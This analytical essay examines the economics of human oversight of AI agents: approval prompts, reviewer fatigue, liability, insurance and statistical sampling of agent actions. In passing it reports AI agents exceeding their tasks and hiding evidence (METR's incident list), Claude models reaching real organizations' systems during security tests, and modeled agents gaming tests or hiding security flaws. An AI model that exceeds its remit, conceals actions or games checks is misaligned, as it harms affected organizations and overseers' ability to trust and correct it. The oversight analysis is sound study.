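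Better displays address a real defect in approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains, and the user can't tell what that code does however carefully they read the prompt.

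Some dangers don't appear in any single approval prompt. An agent might read a customer list, save part of it to a file and later upload that file, and each step could look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a reviewer who approves actions one at a time cannot see this kind of danger, and that a reviewer with a complete log can see it only if willing to piece the steps together. The paper proposes a prompt that restates what the user wanted and shows the combined effect the new action would have with the earlier ones.

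Such a prompt could raise the catch rate considerably for people who read it. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands that were clearly dangerous as written, so a lack of information was not their main problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. A more detailed prompt may also take longer to read. If review time doubled from two minutes to four, a reviewer would review 15 actions an hour instead of 30, and the catch rate would have to double to stop the same number of harmful actions.

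Reviewers may stop more dangerous actions if they are asked to check fewer actions overall. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly at first but becomes less reliable with every action beyond a certain number. An AI model scored 125 agent actions for risk, and the simulation sent those above a chosen score to the reviewer and let the rest go ahead. With a reviewer who tires after 25 actions, sending all 125 let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64 percent with the highest risk scores let 42 percent through, because the reviewer was less tired when checking them.

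As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the simulation doesn't show how fast real people tire. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in their sessions, before fatigue could have had much effect. If their results are typical, sparing reviewers the long series of prompts would raise the catch rate from 5 to 17 percent, a large improvement but still far below 80 percent.

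Reviewers could catch a larger share of dangerous actions if fewer of the prompts they saw were harmless. In the 2005 image searches, people missed 30 percent of targets when one image in a hundred contained one, but 16 percent when one in ten did. A filter that removes mostly harmless actions therefore saves time and makes the reviewer more alert to the rest. Its value depends on correctly deciding which actions are harmless, which is partly a matter of opinion. When Turan had a model judge the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the pragmatic one considered 87 safe and the cautious one 45.

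## When it pays to leave an action unreviewed

A firm can sensibly skip the review of an action that might do harm, because a review costs money and usually finds nothing wrong. It saves money only when the action is harmful and the reviewer stops it. Review therefore pays if

error probability × loss × catch rate > cost of review

where the error probability is the chance that the action is harmful, and the loss is the damage it would do. In the following example, one action in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers catch 90 percent of the harmful ones, and a review costs $2, or two minutes at $60 an hour.

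| Loss from an error | Share the firm bears | Firm's average gain from a review | Best choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | all | $0.45 | skip |
| $5,000 | all | $4.50 | review |
| $5,000 | one fifth | $0.90 | skip |

With these figures, a firm that bears the whole loss breaks even on a $2 review when the loss is about $2,200. If the loss is $5,000 and customers bear four fifths of it, the review prevents $4.50 of damage on average but saves the firm only 90 cents.

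*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives a general form of this rule for insured agents. Stepping in is the best choice exactly when it lowers the expected insurance claim by at least as much as it costs. A firm can step in by asking for a review, moving the agent to a sealed-off environment or stopping it, and each option has its own cost.

A 90 percent catch rate is a generous assumption. At the 13.6 percent that Anthropic measured among its testers, the break-even loss would be about $14,700, so a firm whose reviewers click through prompts spends more on most reviews than they save. A review also costs the firm more than $2 when reviewers are already busy. If enough actions are waiting that would each save $10 if reviewed, the firm loses money by spending two minutes on one that saves $4.50. Until it can hire more people, it should review only the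 actions with the most to save.

The reviewer makes a similar calculation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision and says shallow review is rational if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It cites experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A reviewer rarely pays any of a $5,000 loss, so even when a firm is right to pay $2 for a careful review, the reviewer may only skim.

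Under this rule, a more reliable agent can do more damage. Suppose an error costs $3,000 and a review costs $2. At one error in 1,000 actions, a review saves $2.70, so the firm pays for it, and the errors that reviewers miss cost 30 cents per action. If a new model makes half as many errors, a review saves only $1.35 and the firm stops reviewing. Its total cost falls from $2.30 to $1.50 per action, but damage from errors rises fivefold, from 30 cents to $1.50. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how thoroughly to check the result. The worker's behavior also switches abruptly, and the paper argues that such switches are typical wherever checking is costly.

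### Why cheap calls lower coverage

The price of inference is absent from the break-even rule because the firm pays for the model call whether or not anyone reviews the action. A price cut therefore gives it no reason to stop reviewing an action that it reviews now. It does affect which actions are worth running. An unreviewed action is worth running if

value of the action > cost of inference + error probability × loss

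Having an agent sort a support email might be worth 30 cents to a firm. If one email in 1,000 goes badly wrong and costs $100, errors cost an average of 10 cents per email. The firm would lose 5 cents on each email if inference cost 25 cents, but would gain 15 cents if inference cost 5 cents. Having a person review the sorting would cost $2 per email and save 9 cents in errors, so review isn't worthwhile at any inference price.

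Suppose the firm already reviews 1,000 actions a day that could each cause a $5,000 loss, and cheaper inference adds 4,000 emails.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Review coverage | 100% | 20% |
| Effective coverage | 90% | 18% |
| Share of potential losses prevented | 90% | 83% |
| Expected losses | $500 | $900 |

The emails add $400 a day in expected losses but earn the firm $600 a day after those losses and the cost of inference. The firm still reviews everything it reviewed before, so low review coverage alone doesn't prove carelessness. The share of potential losses prevented is a better guide.

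This result depends on the firm knowing what an error costs. If 80 of the emails, or one in fifty, could lead the agent to delete records worth $5,000, expected losses would rise by about $390 a day, reducing the profit by almost two thirds. Those emails would not be worth giving to the agent at all, because even with a review, each would cost more than the 30 cents it brings in.

A firm can also discard an agent's result without reading it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) analyzes this choice for readers of scientific papers, who can ignore a paper, trust it or check it. Let V be the benefit of a correct result, D the damage from relying on a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. Checking beats ignoring if the probability that the result is correct is at least c/V. It beats trusting if that probability is at most 1 − c/D. No probability meets both conditions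 once c exceeds

V × D / (V + D)

which is always less than V. For a result worth 30 cents, the limit is below 30 cents however unreliable the agent is.

### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* extends this reasoning to every task in an economy. Catalini and colleagues begin with two costs for each task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

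cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment in a young company. In the model, the whole delay adds to the cost of verification, even if the check takes only minutes, because the person who approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers this cost by helping an expert foresee the outcome. But if experts' pay rises faster than their experience, hiring more experienced reviewers makes verification more expensive.

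Firms give a task to agents if automating it costs less than a person's wage. They can afford to verify the result if that costs less than their verification budget, the most they will pay to check it. In the break-even rule, this budget is the firm's gain from a review, such as 45 cents or $4.50. These two conditions divide all tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
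|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60 percent of all tasks, people can afford to verify 50 percent, and 35 percent meet both conditions. The gap is then 10 percentage points, but 25 percent of all tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents work unverified. The gap can therefore understate the share of risky tasks, and Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that it can even be negative while such tasks remain.

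If agents become cheap enough to do everything and verification costs stay the same, the verifiable share in this example rises from 35 to 50 percent of all tasks. People verify more work than before, but the share of the agents' work that they verify falls from 58 to 50 percent.

Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unverified work a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it:

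external cost = (1 − alignment) × unverified share of agents' work × amount of agents' work

Alignment is the degree to which agents do what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the paper's examples of misaligned work is software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. In the model, such work uses up capital and computing power without producing anything people want, and the losses appear only after the feedback delay.

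Alignment is not fixed either. Human oversight maintains it and a positive measurability gap erodes it, so that it settles at

alignment = oversight / (oversight + drift rate × gap)

where the drift rate is the speed at which unverified agents depart from what people intended.

### The future supply of reviewers

Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation reduces the number of people who will be able to verify work later. People gain experience by doing routine tasks, and firms give those tasks to agents first. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simplest version of the model,

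yearly change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − fading rate × experience

so experience settles at (routine work + simulated practice) / fading rate. If routine work halves and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles at a given wage. A $2 review becomes a $4 review, and the break-even loss rises from about $2,200 to $4,400.

Senior experts face a related problem, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". Their corrections become training data that helps agents do more of the experts' work. Each expert still has reason to accept pay for these corrections, because a competitor would otherwise supply the same knowledge.

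The paper cites a decline in demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the argument, but it doesn't show that the next generation of reviewers will be worse. Any decline in reviewers' ability would probably be slow. If experience fades at 5 percent a year, it takes about 14 years for half of the eventual loss to occur.

The equation also assumes that people learn nothing from review. In the equation, someone who spent every working day checking agents' code would gain no experience. That assumption is extreme, although evidence that automation erodes skills, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, suggests that review is a poor substitute for doing the work. Catalini and colleagues do think that AI could speed up training through realistic simulations, but firms would have to pay for this practice, which routine work used to provide as a by-product.

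### Objections and rival models

The model's least realistic assumption is that agents' work counts toward output only if it is verified, so even perfectly aligned agents would contribute nothing when unchecked. In the email example, 999 of every 1,000 unreviewed actions do their job. Anthropic's engineers also revert agent-written and human-written code at similar rates, although they read only a fraction of what agents write. Some unverified work does have hidden faults that cause serious damage, but a realistic model would subtract that damage from the value of the rest.

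The paper is also theoretical and offers no estimates. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and it only sketches many of its extensions. Its conclusions can depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With a gap of 0.4 and oversight of 0.1 (one of the paper's illustrative levels), alignment settles at 20 percent if the drift rate is 1, which suggests a disaster, but at 71 percent if the rate is 0.1, which suggests a manageable problem.

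Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, found the paper fun and took its warning seriously, but wondered whether it was "theory slop". Clark thought parts of the economic theory read like AI-generated text included mainly for show. Catalini and colleagues thank four AI systems for help with the manuscript, but that doesn't show whether the argument is right.

The blog post *Theory Slop*, which was drafted with AI assistance, makes two stronger objections. The first is that under professional licensing, lawyers, doctors and engineers can already lose their careers over unverified work they signed. This is a good reason to expect more review in those professions, where the person who approves the work bears much of the loss. It applies less to an agent that sorts emails or changes a database, because no license is at stake.

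The other objection is that if AI matches human judgment, as Catalini and colleagues expect, it can verify its own output and the bottleneck disappears. Their paper allows for verification by AI, which costs less as computing power grows, but argues that this creates false confidence because the agent and the checker may make the same mistakes. The paper does not estimate how often they do. The size of the human bottleneck depends on that rate and on how many tasks have answers that are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, which the paper treats as safe to automate.

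*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) offers a rival model in which AI work is useful without verification. Each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. When agents divert more capacity to the unauthorized task, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Pinter assumes that agents also value the firm's profit, so the higher profitability of useful work discourages them from diverting still more.

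A risk shared by all firms weakens that restraint. Diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, which would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores. No single owner can noticeably change this risk, so owners ignore their contribution to it and can invest too much in AI.

In Pinter's model, spending more on verification doesn't necessarily help. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit. But moving a small amount of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, because it reduces diversion without losing useful output. For a firm with agents, this would mean buying somewhat fewer actions and checking more of them.

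Pinter asked AI models for plausible values to use in the model. Twelve sets of answers implied that agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of their capacity and that the chance of a common loss would be 0.1 to 1.3 percent. These are informed guesses by AI models about AI misbehavior, and Pinter suggests estimating the model from real data next.

Review can also become easier, so the human limit is less rigid than Catalini and colleagues' phrase "biologically bottlenecked" suggests. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader has to reconstruct it. A clearer structure therefore saves time for each person who checks the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies a similar idea to software and recommends presenting changes so that a reviewer can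 easily challenge their correctness.

If better presentation cut a review from two minutes to 24 seconds without lowering the catch rate, the cost of a review would fall from $2 to 40 cents, and the break-even loss would fall from about $2,200 to $440. Actions with a $500 loss would then be worth reviewing. The 30-cent emails would still not be worth reviewing, because each review would save only 9 cents.

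### What liability would change

Firms review too little when they bear only part of the damage, because review also prevents losses for other people. If the loss is $5,000, a $2 review pays for the firm in the first example only when the firm bears at least 44 percent of that loss. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking can help others by producing tools and knowledge about safety, which gives each firm another reason to leave the checking to others.

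Customers may not pay more for reviewed work either. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes a market in which buyers stop inspecting quality because inspection costs them more than they gain from it. They then pay a price based on average quality, and producers of better work leave the market. Suppose reviewed work is worth $10 to customers and unreviewed work $7. If half of the work is reviewed and customers can't tell which half, they pay $8.50 for either. A firm that spends $2 on review earns $2 less than one that doesn't, although its review adds $3 of value.

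Liability law can increase the share of the loss that the firm bears. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the damage regardless of fault, which brings its calculation close to society's. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due when its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. This is the break-even rule for review without the catch rate, and it counts the whole loss, no matter who suffers it. A firm that skipped the $2 review of an action with a possible $5,000 loss could be negligent, if a court could reconstruct the probabilities.

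Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It makes it harder for defendants to escape blame on the grounds that no person approved the action. They can still present evidence about causation and whether the harm was foreseeable, so the law doesn't make them liable for every error.

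The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that it covers AI and other software. According to a European Parliament summary, the directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and compensates natural persons. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company would therefore have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

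Because the directive targets manufacturers, it mainly encourages companies that sell agents to build in safeguards. It has less effect on what a firm using someone else's agent chooses to review. The EU also withdrew a separate proposal on civil liability for AI, a decision cited in *Insuring the Fallback* (2026).

Full liability can also lead a firm to run fewer actions. Suppose an action is worth $2, inference costs 5 cents, and one in 1,000 unreviewed actions causes a $5,000 loss. A firm that bears a fifth of the loss expects to pay $1 per action for errors, so it runs the action unreviewed and earns 95 cents on average. If the firm bore the whole loss, it would expect to pay $5 per action without review. A $2 review would cut that to 50 cents, but the firm would still lose money, so it would not run the action.

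### How insurance affects the firm's choice

Insurance can undo the incentive to review that liability creates. Suppose a firm's policy covers all but the first $500 of a $5,000 loss, and the premium is the same whether or not anyone reviews the agent's actions. If a $2 review saves the firm 45 cents on average and the insurer $4.05, the firm will skip it. If the insurer instead took $2 off the premium for each reviewed action, the firm would gain 45 cents by reviewing and the insurer would gain $2.05.

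To offer such a discount, an insurer has to know what the agent did and who checked it. Xu and colleagues propose setting premiums from the agent's log, the customer's exposure and the kind of task. Among simulated customers, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. Premiums based only on the product undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000 per task, which would leave the riskiest users with little reason to be careful.

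An accurate insurance premium only moves a loss from one party to another. To prevent losses, the information used to set it must also trigger a review or another control before the agent acts. On the logs of 1,000 real coding tasks, such controls lowered the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent. These losses were calculated from written rules rather than actual claims, because insurers have no completed claims histories for AI agents yet.

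Insurers also face the danger that many agents fail at once. If a faulty update causes thousands of agents to make the same mistake, covering more customers doesn't spread the risk. Xu and colleagues suggest limits on coverage, insurance for the insurers, or public support for such cases.

Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude certain harms caused by generative AI from business liability policies. The insurer Berkley has introduced a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. In July, nobody yet knew how widely insurers would adopt the standard clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the article, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might cover the risk for a higher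 premium. Existing policies may already cover the risk because they don't mention AI.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies that sell agents to fill part of this gap by guaranteeing results and paying when an agent fails. A seller that can check its agents' work cheaply could charge less for the guarantee, so competition would reward sellers that are better at verification.

An insurance exclusion gives a solvent firm more reason to review, because the firm would bear the whole $5,000 loss instead of the first $500. But a firm with $1 million in assets can't cover a $5 million loss. Even with full liability and no insurance, it bears at most a fifth of the damage, so it may do best to skip a review that would be worthwhile for everyone else.

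## Reviewing a sample of actions

To apply the break-even rule, a firm needs the probability that an action is harmful, and it can estimate this by reviewing a random sample. Reviewers also catch some harmful actions in the sample, and people may behave better if they can't tell which of their actions someone will check. However, a sample large enough to estimate an error rate can still be far too small to catch a particular error.

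### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reviewer examines n randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all actions is harmful, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)^n

By the usual 95 percent standard, the upper limit for p is the value at which a sample would come out clean only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

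p ≈ 3/n

If a firm reviews 300 of its agents' actions and finds none harmful, it can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of all their actions are harmful. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is 3 divided by the number of actions reviewed. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that researchers running early medical trials can choose a different confidence level. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the firm would need 460 reviews with no harmful actions to support the same 1 percent limit.

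The formula does not include the total number of actions, so ten hours of review at two minutes per action gives the same upper limit on the error rate whether agents take 24,000 actions a day or 24 million. A firm can therefore track its error rate with a fixed number of reviewers, however cheap inference becomes. But a limit of 1 percent allows up to 240 harmful actions a day at the lower volume and 240,000 at the higher one.

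Low limits require very large samples:

| Upper limit on harmful actions | Clean reviews needed | Reviewer time | Cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours | $600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours | $6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours | $600,000 |

If the reviewer finds one harmful action, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so a sample of 300 gives an upper limit of about 1.6 percent. The limit is not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be much lower. A firm that has reviewed only 30 actions gets a limit of about 10 percent even if its agents never make mistakes. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in drug safety, where the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

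The formula also assumes that reviewers pick actions independently. Reviewing ten pull requests with 90 actions each covers 900 actions, but they aren't independent, because actions in the same pull request share a task and often a mistake. If none of the ten contains a harmful action, the firm can conclude only that less than about 26 percent of all pull requests do. A firm worried about steps that look harmless but do damage in combination has to review whole sessions anyway, and should count sessions instead of actions.

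A sample can also miss a problem because the relevant session transcripts were never in the pool it was drawn from. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August the company noticed that it had overlooked transcripts from other tests with internet access, and it found a fourth incident, from January, in them. Anthropic had searched for incidents rather than drawing a random sample, but a random sample of the same 141,000 transcripts would also have missed the fourth incident.

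For similar reasons, a clean sample of last month's actions may not apply to a model the firm adopted this morning. A firm that changes models every few months has to restart its count each time, which makes a limit of 1 in 100,000 even harder to reach.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harmful events. For agents, this means including the catch rate, c. Reviewers notice a harmful action in the sample with probability c, so the upper limit becomes

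p ≈ 3/(n × c)

If reviewers catch 90 percent of bad actions, 300 reviews that find none put the upper limit on the rate of bad actions at 1.1 percent. If they catch only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic measured among its testers, the limit is 7.4 percent, and the firm would need about 2,200 such reviews to lower it to 1 percent.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on testing whether a parasitic disease has become rare, gives a formula for the expected number of positive results from an imperfect test. Applied to agents, it is

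expected flags = n × [a + (c − a) × p]

where a is the false alarm rate. For example, if 1 percent of 2,400 sampled actions are harmful, the catch rate is 80 percent and the false alarm rate is 2 percent, reviewers flag about 67 actions, 48 of them harmless. Taken at face value, the flags suggest that 2.8 percent of actions are harmful. Solving the formula for p gives the correct 1 percent.

A second reviewer can recheck 67 flagged actions in a little over two hours and remove most of the false alarms. Missed errors are harder to find, because they are scattered among the other 2,333 actions. The firm therefore has to plant known errors to measure its catch rate, and the result is useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

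With these formulas, a firm can work out how much evidence it needs before it stops reviewing a certain kind of action. Let r be the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Skipping review saves money if the error probability is below r/(L × c). A clean sample puts the probability below 3/(n × c), so the firm needs

n = 3L/r

clean reviews, which cost n × r = 3L. The catch rate and the cost of a review cancel out. Good evidence that review isn't worth its cost therefore costs about three times the loss from a single error.

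If an error costs $5,000, the firm has to spend $15,000 on 7,500 reviews that find no errors before it can skip review. That is about three days' work for ten people, and a good investment if agents take thousands of such actions a day. If an error costs $5 million, equivalent evidence costs $15 million, and few firms could justify skipping review on this basis.

### Catching individual errors

If reviewers check a random share f of all actions and k of the actions are harmful, the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action is

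1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share reviewed | 1 harmful action | 10 harmful actions | 100 harmful actions | Number needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% | 29 |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99% | 14 |

If reviewers miss some of the faults in their sample, the chance that they notice any one occurrence of a fault is f, the fraction of actions sampled, times the catch rate. With a 1 percent sample and a 90 percent catch rate, a fault must occur about 330 times before reviewers have a 95 percent chance of noticing it.

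Sampling works well for faults that repeat. Suppose an agent misreads a tax rule and puts the wrong amount on 50 invoices a day. A 1 percent sample has a 39 percent chance of including at least one of them on the first day and a 95 percent chance by the end of the sixth. By then the agent may have sent 300 wrong invoices, but once a reviewer notices the pattern, the firm can search for the others and correct them. The same sample has only a 1 percent chance of including a one-time fault, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a database.

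Even a very large random sample will probably miss very rare events. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then examined those. The search again found the four known incidents, which consisted of seven test runs, and no others as severe. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had about a 1.4 percent chance of including any of the seven runs, and reading it at two minutes per transcript would have taken more than 33,000 hours. Two minutes would also have been far too short to review any of those runs, since each contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

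METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. But no agent on the list effectively erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. The monitoring would have to cover the right log, which a small random sample usually doesn't. METR is also less likely to hear about an incident if the agent erased the evidence.

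### A careful sample or a hurried check of everything

Suppose ten reviewers face 12,000 actions a day. In eight hours they can spend 24 seconds on every action or two minutes on a random fifth of them. If careful reviewers catch 90 percent of the harmful actions they see, they stop 18 percent of all harmful actions (20 percent × 90 percent). If hurried reviewers only match Anthropic's testers, they stop 13.6 percent. With 120 harmful actions a day, careful reviewers stop about 22 and hurried reviewers about 16.

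The sample stops more harmful actions than the hurried check only if careful reviewers catch more than 68 percent of the harmful actions they see, and nobody has measured that rate for agents' actions. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so if a firm kept its reviewers fresh, the hurried check would stop almost as many harmful actions as the sample.

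Reviewing a sample produces a usable estimate of the error rate. A firm that checks every action quickly and finds 16 harmful ones can't tell whether there were 20 or 120 unless it knows its catch rate, and fatigue can change that rate within a day. Both methods miss more than 80 percent of the harmful actions, which may be tolerable for wrong invoices but not for deleted databases.

### Sampling by risk

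Reviewers can stop more harmful actions if they sample risky ones more heavily. Suppose agents take 24,000 actions a day, 240 of them harmful. Under a simple rule, actions that send something outside the firm or change a live database are labeled high-risk. This gives 4,000 high-risk actions, 200 of them harmful, and 20,000 low-risk ones, 40 of them harmful. Ten reviewers can together check 2,400 actions a day, and they catch 80 percent of the harmful ones they check.

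| Plan | High-risk actions reviewed | Low-risk actions reviewed | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every action | 400 | 2,000 | 19 |
| Mostly high-risk | 2,000 | 400 | 81 |
| Only high-risk | 2,400 | 0 | 96 |

When a sample is weighted toward risk, its plain average overstates the rate of harm. In the mostly high-risk plan, reviewers find harm in 3.4 percent of the actions they check, more than three times the true rate. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952, which counts each finding as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Each harmful high-risk action found counts as 2, because its chance of selection was 1 in 2, and each harmful low-risk action counts as 50, because its chance was 1 in 50. On an average day reviewers find 80 harmful high-risk actions and 0.64 harmful low-risk ones, for a weighted total of 160 + 32 =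 192. Dividing by the catch rate of 80 percent gives the correct total of 240.

The corrected estimate is right on average but varies from day to day. On most days reviewers find at most one harmful low-risk action, and each one adds 50 to the count before the correction for missed errors. The firm should therefore combine several weeks of results before it draws conclusions about low-risk actions.

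Reviewing only high-risk actions would stop about 15 more harmful actions a day, but the firm could no longer check whether its idea of low risk is still correct. It would have no information about the other 20,000 actions, and no correction can make up for a selection chance of zero. If a new model started making dangerous mistakes in supposedly low-risk work, nobody would notice until the damage appeared. The same problem arises when software, rather than a simple rule, chooses which actions people review.

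The correction works only if the firm sets and records each action's chance of selection before anyone looks at the actions. Reviewers can still examine anything that seems suspicious, but those extra cases don't belong in the estimate. The catch rate may also differ between the groups, because people notice a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the firm should plant test errors in both.

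### Precedents in factories and auditing

Manufacturers had a similar problem a century ago, when they produced more parts than inspectors could examine. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed sampling plans for judging a whole batch from a random sample. An inspector accepts the batch if the sample has few enough defects. Otherwise inspectors go through the entire batch.

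A firm could use such a plan for work that can wait. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 emails to customers, and the firm sends the batch only if a reviewer finds no errors in a random sample of 60. If the reviewer finds an error, people check all 1,000 emails and correct those with errors.

| Share of drafts with errors | Chance that the batch passes | Average number of drafts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
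| 0.1% | 94% | 115 |
| 1% | 55% | 486 |
| 5% | 5% | 957 |

If reviewers catch every error they see, the average share of sent emails that are bad never exceeds about 0.6 percent, however bad the drafts are, because nearly all bad batches get a full check. But the firm has to keep reviewers in reserve, because a faulty update that raises the error rate from 0.1 to 5 percent increases the review work about eightfold.

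In 1943 Dodge published a version for continuous production, which suits agents better because their actions arrive in a stream. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row have no defects. They then check only a random fraction until they find a defect, when they return to checking everything. With a run of 100 and a fraction of 5 percent, people would review on average about 5.5 percent of actions if 0.1 percent were harmful, 13 percent if 1 percent were harmful, and 90 percent if 5 percent were harmful. A firm could also return to full review whenever it installs a new model, without waiting for the first error.

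When some errors matter more than others, auditors can use monetary unit sampling, in which they select individual dollars instead of invoices and examine the invoice each dollar belongs to. If a firm's agents made $1 million in purchases and the auditor picks every 10,000th dollar from a random starting point, the auditor is certain to examine every invoice of at least $10,000 and has a 5 percent chance of examining a given $500 invoice. If all 100 selections are correct, the rule of three gives an upper limit on overpayments of about 3 percent of the total, or $30,000.

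For other actions, the firm can use the possible loss in place of the invoice amount. In an earlier example, agents took 1,000 actions a day with a possible loss of $5,000 each and sorted 4,000 emails with a possible loss of $100 each. If the firm selected one action for every $20,000 of possible loss, it would review an average of 250 of the $5,000 actions and 20 of the emails a day. But the firm has to guess the possible loss from a command, while an auditor can read the amount on an invoice. The firm would rarely select a script that somebody wrongly valued at $100, even if the script could delete the customer database. Auditors have the same difficulty with a debt recorded far below its true value.

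### Whether sampling deters misconduct

In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher analyzed how a limited number of inspections could enforce an arms control agreement. Game theorists now call such problems inspection games. In a simple version for a firm, an employee chooses whether to follow a rule or break it, and the firm chooses whether to spend r on a check. An employee who breaks the rule gains g if nobody notices and receives a penalty F if somebody does.

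Neither side can settle on one choice. If the firm always checked, the employee would follow the rule and the checks would be wasted, but if the firm then stopped checking, breaking the rule would pay again. In equilibrium both sides therefore choose at random. The employee has nothing to gain from switching when

f × c = g/(g + F)

where f is the share of actions the firm checks and c is the catch rate. Suppose a contractor saves $50 by letting an agent skip a required test and loses $950 if caught. The firm must then catch 5 percent of violations. It can do this by checking 5.6 percent of the work at a 90 percent catch rate, but would have to check 37 percent at a catch rate of 13.6 percent.

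The firm has no reason to check more or less when the probability of a violation × L × c equals r. This is the same break-even rule as before. With a $5,000 loss, a $2 review and a 90 percent catch rate, the contractor breaks the rule about once in 2,250 opportunities. Higher penalties reduce the number of checks the firm needs, but in this equilibrium they don't reduce violations. The firm can do better by committing in advance to check slightly more than 5.6 percent of the work, so that the contractor always expects to lose by breaking the rule. It must then keep checking even after months without a violation, when the reviews look like a waste of money.

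Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) tested deterrence in a randomized experiment with Denmark's tax agency, covering more than 40,000 taxpayers. The agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the earlier audits and the letters increased the income that people reported themselves. They had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the agency, where there was almost no evasion. For firms that use AI agents, this suggests that a reliable record of who approved each action may deter misconduct at least as well as occasional checks.

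The threat of an audit can also backfire. In a Minnesota experiment from the 1990s, the state told randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Those with low and middle incomes reported more income, but those with high incomes reported less. Joel Slemrod and colleagues suggested that wealthy taxpayers may have treated the return as an opening bid in a negotiation.

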